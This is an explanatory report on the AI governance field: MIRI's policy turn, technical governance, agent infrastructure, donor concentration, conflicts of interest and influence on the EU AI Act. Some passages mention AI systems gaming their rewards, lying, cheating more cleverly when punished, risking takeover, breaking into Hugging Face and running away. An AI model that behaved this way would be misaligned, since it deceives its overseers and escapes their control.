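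In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and communication over research. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. The chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave two reasons. MIRI's staff had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed them more than they expected. They had also found the public and politicians much more willing to listen. At a US Senate forum in 2023, for example, the majority leader opened by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

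Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later.

Some people at MIRI disagreed. Lisa Thiergart argued in a footnote to the announcement that MIRI was best at research. She wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards and experiments that would convince scientific advisers and company leaders. She did not expect much regulatory success within one to three years.

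MIRI's strategy depends on the judgement that nobody will solve alignment in time. A commenter defending MIRI wrote that without this premise they would be much less keen on government intervention. MIRI's own failures are real but limited evidence for the premise, because its researchers shared a particular way of thinking about the problem. MIRI also judged a worldwide halt more likely than a breakthrough in alignment, but both chances are small, and people who mostly agree with MIRI could easily rank them the other way round.

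MIRI's staff have since become more certain. MIRI (2025) described two main teams, for communications and governance, and a small amount of continuing alignment research. That year, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a bestselling book arguing that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die. In an interview in Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares compared safety teams at AI companies to alchemists who install extractor fans, which make the laboratory safer but don't make the potion of immortality work.

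MIRI's governance researchers have drafted the treaty that this view requires. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting dangerous advances until development can continue without catastrophic risk. Governments would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. In the July 2026 version, they believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

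Some people who still do technical work now share some of MIRI's conclusions. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and will cheat or lie to get them. Punishing a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks no proposed remedy is reliable yet. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano still leads a centre for theoretical alignment research, but he thinks the world should probably slow AI development now, until it has the security and governance to stop later if necessary.

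### Technical work in the service of governance

Scher and colleagues' treaty would need inspectors who can tell what a distant data centre is computing. This is an engineering problem, but solving it would not make any AI system better behaved. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) named this kind of work "technical AI governance" and surveyed its open problems. The paper defines it as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. The definition excludes work that directly makes AI systems safer, which belongs to alignment and other technical safety research.

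Such work can help governance in three ways. It can identify a need for action, for example by tracking how fast AI-generated video is improving. It can inform a decision, such as whether to make developers register their models or only disclose facts about them. It can also add options. Many governments are interested in watermarks, hidden signals that mark a picture or text as AI-made, but officials can't sensibly require them until someone knows how easy they are to remove.

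Reuel and colleagues arranged the open problems in a grid. One side lists possible targets of governance: data, compute, models and algorithms, and the use of finished systems. The other lists six abilities that would help govern them.

| Ability | An unsolved problem |
|---|---|
| Assessment | Testing reliably what a model can do |
| Access | Letting outsiders study training data without exposing private information |
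| Verification | Proving where a chip is, or what it has been used to compute |
| Security | Preventing thieves from copying a model |
| Operationalisation | Turning an aim in a law into a precise technical requirement |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Predicting what AI will be able to do next, and tracing who supplies the parts |

Solving some of these problems can make others worse. Giving more outsiders access to a model creates more chances to steal it. A chip that reports what it is computing could reveal a secret training run, but it could also let a government spy on lawful users. Reuel and colleagues call many of the tools speculative, don't promise that anyone can build them, and say that solving every problem on the list would not solve AI governance. Engineers can't decide, for instance, which countries should have a say in international rules.

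Researchers do not always have to choose between governance and technical alignment, because some technical work contributes to governance. A cryptographer who doubts that alignment research will succeed can work on treaty verification without retraining as a political scientist. Testing models for dangerous abilities serves both fields, since a developer can use the results to fix a model and a regulator can use them to delay its release.

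### Who answers for an AI agent?

AI agents give governance researchers another reason to study more than alignment. Suppose a woman is selling a car online and an AI agent offers to buy it. The agent's developer may have trained it well, but she can't tell. She also doesn't know who sent the agent, whether that person has agreed to pay, or whom to sue if the payment is fraudulent.

According to the original summary of *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which is still on GovAI's website, alignment techniques can't assure someone doing business with an AI agent that a human will be held responsible if the agent's user tells it to break the law. LawAI's proposed "law-following" agents would refuse such an order, but a seller would still have to trust that she was dealing with one of them.

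Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose systems outside the agent that would deal with this. They compare agents to drivers. Driving lessons improve the driver, as alignment training improves the agent, but roads also need traffic lights, emergency lanes and number plates. For agents, they describe three kinds of infrastructure:

- Attribution links an agent to a person or company, and records checked facts about it, such as which tools it can use.
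- Interaction covers separate channels for agents' traffic, ways for people to step in, and protocols that let agents communicate and make binding commitments to each other.
- Response covers reports of harmful incidents and "rollbacks", which undo what an agent has done, much as a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment.

The car seller's website could refuse every agent without a valid identity. The buyer's name would not have to be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only if the seller had a legal claim. The seller would then know that somebody would be held responsible for the agent, even if she never learned who.

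In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk to alignment researchers, Chan called alignment "important and necessary" and offered infrastructure as a backup. He argued that a backup is needed because agents may behave well in training but badly in situations their developers did not foresee, and because companies under competitive pressure may not do enough to align them. An agent has to reach someone before it can cheat them, so websites that turn it away limit the harm it can do.

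These tools have weaknesses. An identity system is useful only if many websites recognise it, and a dominant company might design one that shuts out rivals' agents. A flawed protocol is also very hard to replace once everybody uses it. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide, because the internet's routing system accepts whatever routes providers announce. Adoption of a safer version has been slow. Rollbacks could make users careless, and they cannot undo an injury caused by a robot.

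Knowing who sent an agent also doesn't settle who should pay. If a hacker hijacked the car buyer's agent, a court would still have to divide the blame among the buyer, the developer and whoever failed to stop the hacker. Chan and colleagues say their tools don't resolve this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes agent infrastructure among its priorities, but describes it as less mature at detecting and remedying harm, which would matter most to someone who has lost money.

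The proposal is still the clearest case of governance work that alignment can't replace. Even with a perfect alignment method, the seller would still need some evidence that this agent's developer had used it.

### Present harms and corporate power

Sociotechnical researchers, including many at AI Now and Data & Society, study technology and society as a single system. They object to much of this debate because they think both alignment researchers and people who plan for superintelligence pay too little attention to harm that is already happening and to the companies that profit from it.

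An employer might, for example, buy hiring software that rejects applicants with gaps in their careers, and the program does exactly what the employer intends. By the usual definition it is aligned. A woman who spent three years caring for her father is still turned down, and may never learn why. Frontier regulation would not help her either, because such a small program falls far below any compute threshold. Alignment researchers ask whether a system obeys, but she would want to know whom it obeys and whether she has any power over them.

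Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender 2026) that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from its first use in a 1950s grant proposal. The term now covers programs that predict protein shapes, translate text and supposedly recognise criminals from their faces. Using one name for them suggests that a single technology can do all these things, which gives the worst programs some of the credibility that the best have earned.

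This warning is useful to anyone drafting a law, since rules for "AI" in general will fit most of these programs badly. It is a weaker objection to research on frontier models. The same general-purpose model can now translate a letter, write software and help prove a theorem, so a regulator has a reason beyond marketing to treat it as one technology.

Another reason to study governance is political. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that much of the left has refused to engage seriously with what AI might do, and has ceded the debate to the right. If AI becomes powerful enough to replace most workers, people who care about labour and corporate power will have more reason than anyone to prepare for it.

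In his handbook chapter, Dafoe rejects the idea that people focused on present AI problems and people focused on more extreme ones are rivals. He thought they need much of the same research and policy, and recommended solving present problems in ways that will also work for more extreme ones. Independent audits might do this, since an auditor with legal powers could examine hiring software as well as a frontier model. But someone has to decide which companies to audit first, and AVERI's proposed audits concentrate on a few frontier developers, so shared methods don't guarantee any help for job applicants rejected by hiring software.

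### The "missing quadrant"

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, disagree with parts of every position so far. They sort people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change. They say many AI company leaders accept the power and ignore the obstacles, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. Other people understand the obstacles well but want to protect existing institutions from change.

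Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take seriously both AI's potential and the obstacles to realising it. In medicine, for example, an enthusiast might say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic might answer that clinical trials take years. They think the sceptic is right but should also ask how to make trials faster without making them dangerous.

Some researchers regard alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences against AI risks. They consider resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected part. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they would not rely on every developer aligning its models or on keeping the models out of the wrong hands. For example, a hospital that patches its software quickly and can run on paper for a week is safer from hackers, whatever model they use.

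They also doubt that AI is close to automating AI research by itself. They see a widening gap between its performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests often, as they should, because such results can go out of date within months.

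Their argument about obstacles applies better to benefits than to attacks. A hospital needs years to reorganise itself around a new tool, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need anyone to adopt them. Resilience also works only if people survive the first disaster and learn from it, and Soares denies that they would with superintelligence. He told Exame that today's systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and that there will be no second chance once they would succeed.

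### Where the positions conflict

Much of the disagreement is about who should do what, and people can settle it by working on what suits them. A political scientist who studies treaties would probably make a poor alignment researcher, and few alignment researchers would enjoy drafting treaties. Both fields could use more people. The choice between them matters mainly to donors and to engineers who could do either job.

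Other disagreements can't be settled by dividing the work, because one side's plan would damage the other's. Alexander's Plan C depends on careful companies staying in the lead and employing excellent alignment teams. Yoshua Bengio has urged safety-minded staff to leave those companies, and some campaigners want careful companies to stop even if their rivals continue. A researcher who resigns won't be there when the company decides how to spend its last two months. Alexander objects most strongly to people who would give up Plan C for little or no increase in the chance of a global pause.

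MIRI also wants different things from governments than Kapoor and colleagues do. Soares proposes that America and China treat advanced chips like nuclear weapons material, with known locations and international monitoring. This makes sense only if governments can stop dangerous models from being built. If capable models will spread anyway, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, officials would do better to use their limited money and political support to prepare hospitals, banks and power companies. A country could do some of each, but halting AI development would hold back the useful AI that Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to adopt.

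The sociotechnical critics disagree most sharply with anyone who would protect the public by relying on a few large companies. Licensing frontier developers, carrying out Plan C and even doing alignment research within a company all become easier when few companies compete and the careful ones are well ahead. Someone who thinks the power of those companies is the main danger would have to oppose that arrangement even if every model the companies released were perfectly aligned.

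## Who pays for this research, and how independent is it?

Most AI governance institutes rely on donations, and one donor has given far more than any other. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, supplied most of GovAI's early money and nearly all of CSET's. AI companies pay for their own policy teams, and some also give outsiders money or free use of their models.

### Where the money comes from

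Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training and connecting people who want to enter the field) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Governance research isn't listed among these categories, so its share is unclear.

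Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but it is recruiting other donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives this recruitment as the reason for its new name.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a much smaller donor, distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*, a copy of a public grant record, lists about $756,000 for GovAI in 2025, or 6 per cent of what GovAI spent that year. All but $60,000 of this was matching pledges, which depend on gifts from other people.

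GovAI also received money in 2025 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and from individuals who gave through donation websites. The Hewlett Foundation, which is not part of the longtermist movement, has supported CSET several times. Its *Georgetown University For The Center For Security And Emerging Technology* records a one-year grant of $275,000 in October 2024.

AI companies don't seem to publish budgets for their policy research. The Anthropic Institute began with about 30 people. GovAI spent roughly $300,000 per full-time employee in 2025. At that rate, a team of 30 would cost about $9 million a year, though Anthropic probably spends a good deal more per person.

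Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also pay for outside research through the AI Safety Fund, along with Tallinn and several foundations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, which the four companies founded, then took over. One purpose of the fund is to support independent tests of AI models, so the companies' own association now manages money for testing their products.

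### How much comes from the largest donor?

According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on GovAI, Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million by July 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. Open Philanthropy gave about 80 per cent of the money from these three funders. Its share of GovAI's total funding was lower because GovAI had other donors, but GovAI said it was more than half.

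CSET received about $105 million from Open Philanthropy for 2019 to 2025. Other recorded gifts total about $6 million, so Open Philanthropy gave roughly 95 per cent of the recorded total. If unlisted donors gave another $10 million, its share would still be 87 per cent.

MATS, which mostly trains technical researchers, publishes every gift it receives. Its *Financial Transparency* shows that $20.0 million of the $20.9 million MATS received in cash in 2025 came from Coefficient and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

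AVERI's funding is less concentrated. When it launched, Brundage wrote that no donor provided a majority of it. The donors he listed include Coefficient, the audit advocates at Fathom, the investor Geoff Ralston, and Craig Falls, who is also one of CSET's largest recent donors.

| Institution | Period | Largest donor's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Up to July 2022 | Between 50% and 80% |
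| CSET | 2019 to 2025 | About 95% of known gifts |
| MATS | 2025 | 96% of cash gifts |
| AVERI | At its launch in January 2026 | Less than 50% |
| GovAI, IAPS and LawAI | 2025 | Not published |

GovAI names its main donors for 2025 but gives no amounts. LawAI's annual report thanks a "diverse group" of supporters without naming any, so it is unclear how much of its income comes from Coefficient. IAPS says only that its money comes from nonprofit funders and individuals. A grant record copied in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* shows $11.5 million from Open Philanthropy over two years. That averages more per year than LawAI spent in 2025, so it is very likely most of IAPS's income.

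These institutes regularly ask AI companies to disclose more about themselves. They should publish the share of their funding that comes from their largest donor, which would take one line in an annual report.

Depending on one donor is also a practical risk. In 2022 several nonprofits were counting on grants from the Future Fund, which distributed money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX then collapsed in a fraud, and the grants never arrived. Coefficient's money is far safer, but an institute that gets 95 per cent of its income from one foundation would have to dismiss most of its staff if the foundation lost interest.

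### Does one donor set the agenda?

Critics who doubt that this research is independent often rely on an October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It mainly covered the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists as fellows in Congress, government agencies and think tanks, and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

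By the time of the article, the three senators working most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biological security. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, was proposing licences for advanced AI. His Horizon fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

American law allows nonprofits to pay for staff in this way, but Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought such fellows should avoid any subject on which their funder wants a particular policy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby paying for Congress's foreign policy experts through a foundation that looked separate.

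Two computer scientists, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, worried more that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from biased software, misinformation and lost privacy. RAND's spokesman said that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. But Venkatasubramanian thought Congress had a very short attention span for technology, and he expected it to make one attempt to deal with AI and then move on. If he was right, time spent on distant risks would leave less for present ones.

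Remco Zwetsloot, who had left CSET to run Horizon, answered that the programme had no policy goals, didn't choose fellows for their views on AI risk and didn't tell them which office to join. But Politico's reporters found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophes, and also promised ideological diversity. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

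Politico's reporters established that people paid with Open Philanthropy's money had excellent access, but not that any fellow had changed a bill. Most of the senators' offices that replied said the senator or permanent staff made the decisions, and one said its fellow had little to do with AI. Fortune (2023) summarised the article as showing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" influencing Washington, but the reporters had found many of the placements on Horizon's public website.

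RAND is a better example of secrecy. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million to study the risks of advanced AI. That month Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, sent several people a detailed plan for licensing AI and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND's spokesman said that the plan wasn't finished, and that RAND doesn't let donors affect its conclusions. But even an unfinished plan can influence a bill once 40 congressional staff have it, so the public should be able to read it too.

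A donor can influence research without giving orders, because it chooses which institutes to support and anyone who wants another grant can guess what it likes. But CSET is good evidence that this influence has limits. Open Philanthropy hoped CSET would make officials less preoccupied with technological superiority, yet much of CSET's recent work is about competition with China. Open Philanthropy probably had more effect on which institutes existed than on what they concluded.

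Coefficient still has a lot of power for one foundation. In October 2025, it admitted that it supplied a "concentrated share" of the philanthropic money for AI safety and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the admission and discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

### Senator Cruz's complaint

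In November 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate GovAI. He thought it should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who do political work in America for a foreign government, organisation or person.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) lists Cruz's evidence about GovAI. GovAI was holding a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI safety institute. It had responded to American agencies' requests for comments, and its staff had met policymakers in Washington. A draft government guide to managing the misuse of AI models cited GovAI several times, and most of its directors were foreign.

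These facts show that GovAI was largely British and wanted to affect American policy, both of which were already public. Cruz did not identify any instruction or payment from the British government, and GovAI's largest known donor was American. A foreign nonprofit can also count as a foreign principal, so it matters which part of GovAI controls the other. Cruz called the American organisation a "shell subsidiary", but GovAI's annual report for 2025 describes the British company as the subsidiary. GovAI told Reuters that it was aware of Cruz's request.

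Cruz also accused GovAI of focusing on "left-wing social policy", because it counted unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Critics in Politico had complained of nearly the opposite, that Open Philanthropy's network ignored ordinary social harms. An institute with a single large donor is easy for both sides to attack. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later brought the complaints about Horizon and RAND to conservative readers.

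### Ties to AI companies

Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. When Politico published its article, Luke Muehlhauser was running Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants while on Anthropic's board. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was running RAND and was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company.

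Some critics concluded that the network supported licensing because it would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from new competitors. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that its grant to OpenAI bought no shares, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that rules for frontier models would cost large companies more than small ones. Altman did support licensing, but Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, publicly opposed it because it looked like "picking winners". His opposition is hard to reconcile with a plan to enrich Anthropic.

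Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares into philanthropy, so the nonprofits he supports will have more to spend if Anthropic does well. Researchers who depend on his grants therefore have a small interest in the company's success, even if they own no shares.

GovAI faced a more direct conflict in 2021, when it announced that Allan Dafoe would help lead it while working at DeepMind. A reader objected that DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company, whose share price could fall because of regulation. GovAI's research agenda included how governments could take control of AI companies, and the reader asked what would happen to that work.

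GovAI replied that it hadn't yet settled the rules, but that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of any decisions the conflict affected. For example, if GovAI ranked AI companies by how responsibly they behaved, Dafoe would have no say in the ranking. GovAI also planned a board without a majority from industry.

GovAI then adopted a policy under which the director makes the final decisions and anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest should withdraw from a decision. Someone with a strong conflict should not even offer an opinion. GovAI also said that it "does not currently accept" donations from for-profit organisations, so it could accept them later. The reader had asked for a permanent ban, since researchers who hope for a company's future funding may go easy on it now.

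Withdrawing from decisions works well once a decision comes up, but it doesn't help if a junior researcher, knowing where Dafoe works, never proposes the ranking. GovAI dealt with most of this problem in 2024, when Dafoe left its board. GovAI now says its directors come from academia, philanthropy and policy, whereas its old policy also listed industry. That policy was still on GovAI's website in May 2026, although it described a fiscal sponsor that GovAI had left two years earlier.

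The institutes' boards still draw on a small group of people. At the start of 2026 Helen Toner ran CSET and was a director of GovAI, and two of LawAI's four directors worked at GovAI and the Oxford Martin initiative. Such directors understand the work, but they may find it awkward to tell friends that their institute is failing. But people who have worked with a company don't always take its side. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another GovAI director, were on OpenAI's board in 2023 and voted to dismiss Altman.

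Researchers' future jobs may affect their independence as much as their past ones. GovAI's 2025 fellows have gone on to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among other places. A fellow with three months to impress people has good reason not to annoy a likely employer, and none of these rules covers that incentive.

### Does the research make companies look responsible?

Critics of corporate power can object to this research even when it is honest and unpaid. If GovAI's researchers comment on a company's draft safety framework and the company ignores their most important suggestion, the company can still truthfully say that it consulted independent experts.

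AVERI's test of a Google model in 2026 shows why the objection is hard to dismiss. Evaluators usually have to send their questions through the company's system, where the company could read them and prepare its next model for the same test. The company could give evaluators a copy of the model to keep the questions private, but it doesn't want the model to be stolen.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains how AVERI, Google and their partners got around the problem by using a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Both sides first approved the program that would run there. Google then put in its encrypted model, and AVERI put in encrypted questions. Only AVERI could read the answers.

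The protection was incomplete. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services certified that the enclave was working. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was the fastest and cheapest in a family Google had released the year before. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no score, so Google could announce a new kind of independent test without the public learning the result.

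It was useful for AVERI and Google to try out the method, because a company can't train a model to answer questions it can't see. AVERI also took no payment. But if later tests of Google's best models also end in confidential reports, the public will have little reason to trust those models more.

Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is accountable. Voluntary reviews can improve a company's reputation without giving anyone power over it. An institute can partly answer this criticism by publishing findings that embarrass the companies it works with. For example, GovAI's researchers criticised safety frameworks that let a company relax its safeguards after a rival's release, and METR reported on OpenAI's runaway agents.

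### Rules about company money

Many nonprofits refuse company money, but their rules differ. AI Now stopped taking money from corporate donors in mid-2022, according to its statement quoted by Longterm Wiki. METR told Transformer that it also refuses money from company executives and from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. CFG, a European think tank, only rules out companies and governments as its main source of money, according to its funding principles.

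Others accept some company money and limit or disclose it. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10 per cent of the total. Epoch AI lists paid or joint work with OpenAI and Google DeepMind on its website, though it may leave out projects worth less than $30,000.

| Institution | Money from AI companies |
|---|---|
| GovAI, IAPS | No donations from any for-profit organisation |
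| AI Now | No corporate donations |
| METR | None from companies, their executives or close working contacts |
| AVERI | No cash from frontier companies or their executives, but free model use |
| FAR.AI | Up to 10% of yearly revenue |
| Epoch AI | Accepted, with larger projects listed |
| CSET | Accepted, with donors named in broad bands |

AVERI accepts credits for using models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Credits are less tempting than cash because they can't pay salaries. But an institute that tests models needs access to them, and if Anthropic withdrew access to Claude, no other donor could replace it. The credits would threaten AVERI's independence less if the companies promised them for several years, whatever AVERI published.

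AVERI also takes donations from current and former company employees who are not executives. Kahn quotes Brundage describing them as people who "know where the bodies are buried". They may well want their employers to face tougher audits, but many probably own shares that could lose value after a bad audit. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI and would benefit from more auditing. By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted.

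Refusing all company money makes an institute more dependent on foundations. IAPS takes nothing from companies but received $11.5 million from one foundation. FAR.AI has to work closely with developers, so its limit on company funding is a sensible compromise. It could lose every company contract and still have 90 per cent of its income.

These rules will matter more once the law requires audits. From 2028 Illinois will make the largest AI developers hire independent auditors, so the companies will be paying the people who check them. A company choosing between a strict auditor and a lenient one at the same price will be tempted to choose the lenient one, and the strict auditor will lose business. Brundage has suggested that companies could "pay but not select", or that the industry could contribute to a shared fund. An auditor would then gain nothing by being lenient.

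### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can also put pressure on nonprofits they don't fund. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought subpoenas from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode. Encode is a nonprofit that campaigned for SB 53, a California bill on the safety of frontier AI. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that one subpoena was for Encode and the other for Calvin himself.

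Elon Musk, who now runs a rival to OpenAI, was suing the company he had helped found. Encode had sent the court a brief supporting some of his arguments. According to a report quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's role in founding Encode, and any messages between Encode, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Calvin said there weren't any.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was trying to intimidate anyone. He said Encode had taken Musk's side early on, and OpenAI wanted to find out whether Encode had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. According to The Decoder, he also said that using a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, but had only commented on how it should fit with other standards. The Decoder also reports that Tyler Johnston, who founded another watchdog called the Midas Project,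 said his organisation had received a nearly identical subpoena.

OpenAI understandably wanted to know whether Musk was secretly paying its critics. But a subpoena costs a small nonprofit far more than it costs OpenAI, because the nonprofit has to search its files and pay a lawyer even if there is nothing to find. Encode and the Midas Project, which were subpoenaed, are campaign groups, but a researcher could easily conclude from their experience that publishing criticism of OpenAI carries the same risk. Nonprofits that publish their donors' names can at least answer questions about secret funding at little expense.

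### New money from Anthropic

The next large source of money may be Anthropic's founders and staff. All seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In March 2026 Transformer estimated that this would come to $37.8 billion if Anthropic went public at its February valuation of $380 billion. That is nearly ten times the total Coefficient had given away.

By June Anthropic was worth $965 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (2026). If each founder still owned about 1.8 per cent, as Transformer assumed, the promises would be worth about $97 billion. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October.

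Nobody can force the founders to give this money, and rich people often take years to keep such promises. Critics complain that most people who signed the Giving Pledge, a similar promise by billionaires, have not yet followed through (Fortune, 2026). Staff may give sooner. In February Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion in shares, and AVERI's donors already include employees of frontier companies.

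Much of the money from Anthropic donors will go to bed nets, politics or other causes. Even a small part of it could make governance institutes less dependent on Coefficient, but many institutes would then depend on people whose wealth comes from a company the institutes study. These donors may also prefer research that helps companies behave better to campaigns to stop them. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, already accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. If donors let Coefficient choose the recipients, as some probably will, funding will grow without becoming much more varied.

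Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that independent organisations review its safety claims, and requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best suited to be reviewers. METR's rules would exclude some of those donations. Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from employees of frontier companies.

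## Has the research changed what governments and companies do?

Researchers have changed some rules, and in a few cases the evidence is good. GovAI's Markus Anderljung helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, RAND staff helped write an American executive order, and Anthropic credited a nonprofit with the idea behind its first safety framework. In many other cases, the public record shows only that officials met researchers or came to similar conclusions. Some gains didn't last. Donald Trump revoked the executive order less than fifteen months after Joe Biden signed it.

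### What would show influence

Institutes usually report their influence by listing examples, such as a minister attending an event, an agency citing a paper, or a new law including something a researcher had recommended. These are weak evidence. An official may decide first and look for a supporting citation afterwards. Lobbyists and campaigners also meet officials and may have influenced the same decision. A law and a paper may share an idea because both took it from somewhere else.

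A text that changed because of the research is much better evidence of influence. Showing this requires an earlier draft, a later one, and a reason to connect the change to the research, such as a statement by whoever made the change. Even then, the change might have happened without the research.

By this standard, many of the institutes' own claims are impossible to check. CSET, for example, reports that its study of Chinese military contracts "informed congressional oversight efforts" on chip exports, and that its staff directly inform the Pentagon's policies, but it doesn't name a policy that changed. The claims may well be true. Officials often prefer not to credit outsiders, and researchers give much of their advice in private, so a lack of public evidence doesn't prove that an institute had no effect.

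### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's drafts show a more complicated history than a simple success for GovAI, even though compute thresholds are one of the field's best-known proposals.

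The European Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and had no compute threshold. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested in an appendix to their paper that a regulator could cover any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and gave 10^26 FLOP as an example. That October, Biden's executive order used the same number, and Google (2023) warned EU negotiators that such thresholds might be poor proxies for risk.

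IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* reports that in November 2023 the European Parliament's two lead negotiators drafted four criteria of their own, with firm thresholds. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating draft of 28 November, set the compute threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations. Ten days later the negotiators agreed on 10^25.

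*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an article that appeared soon after the deal, credits GovAI with introducing the idea of regulating capable models by their compute. This is useful evidence of GovAI's influence, but RCG, another policy research group, also recommended compute thresholds to the negotiators in its *Position Paper*, and Biden's order had already made the method familiar. ChatGPT probably mattered more than any paper. EU governments had adopted their negotiating position within days of its release, and its success made lawmakers reconsider how to treat general-purpose models. Once they wanted stricter rules for the most powerful ones, they needed a way to identify them.

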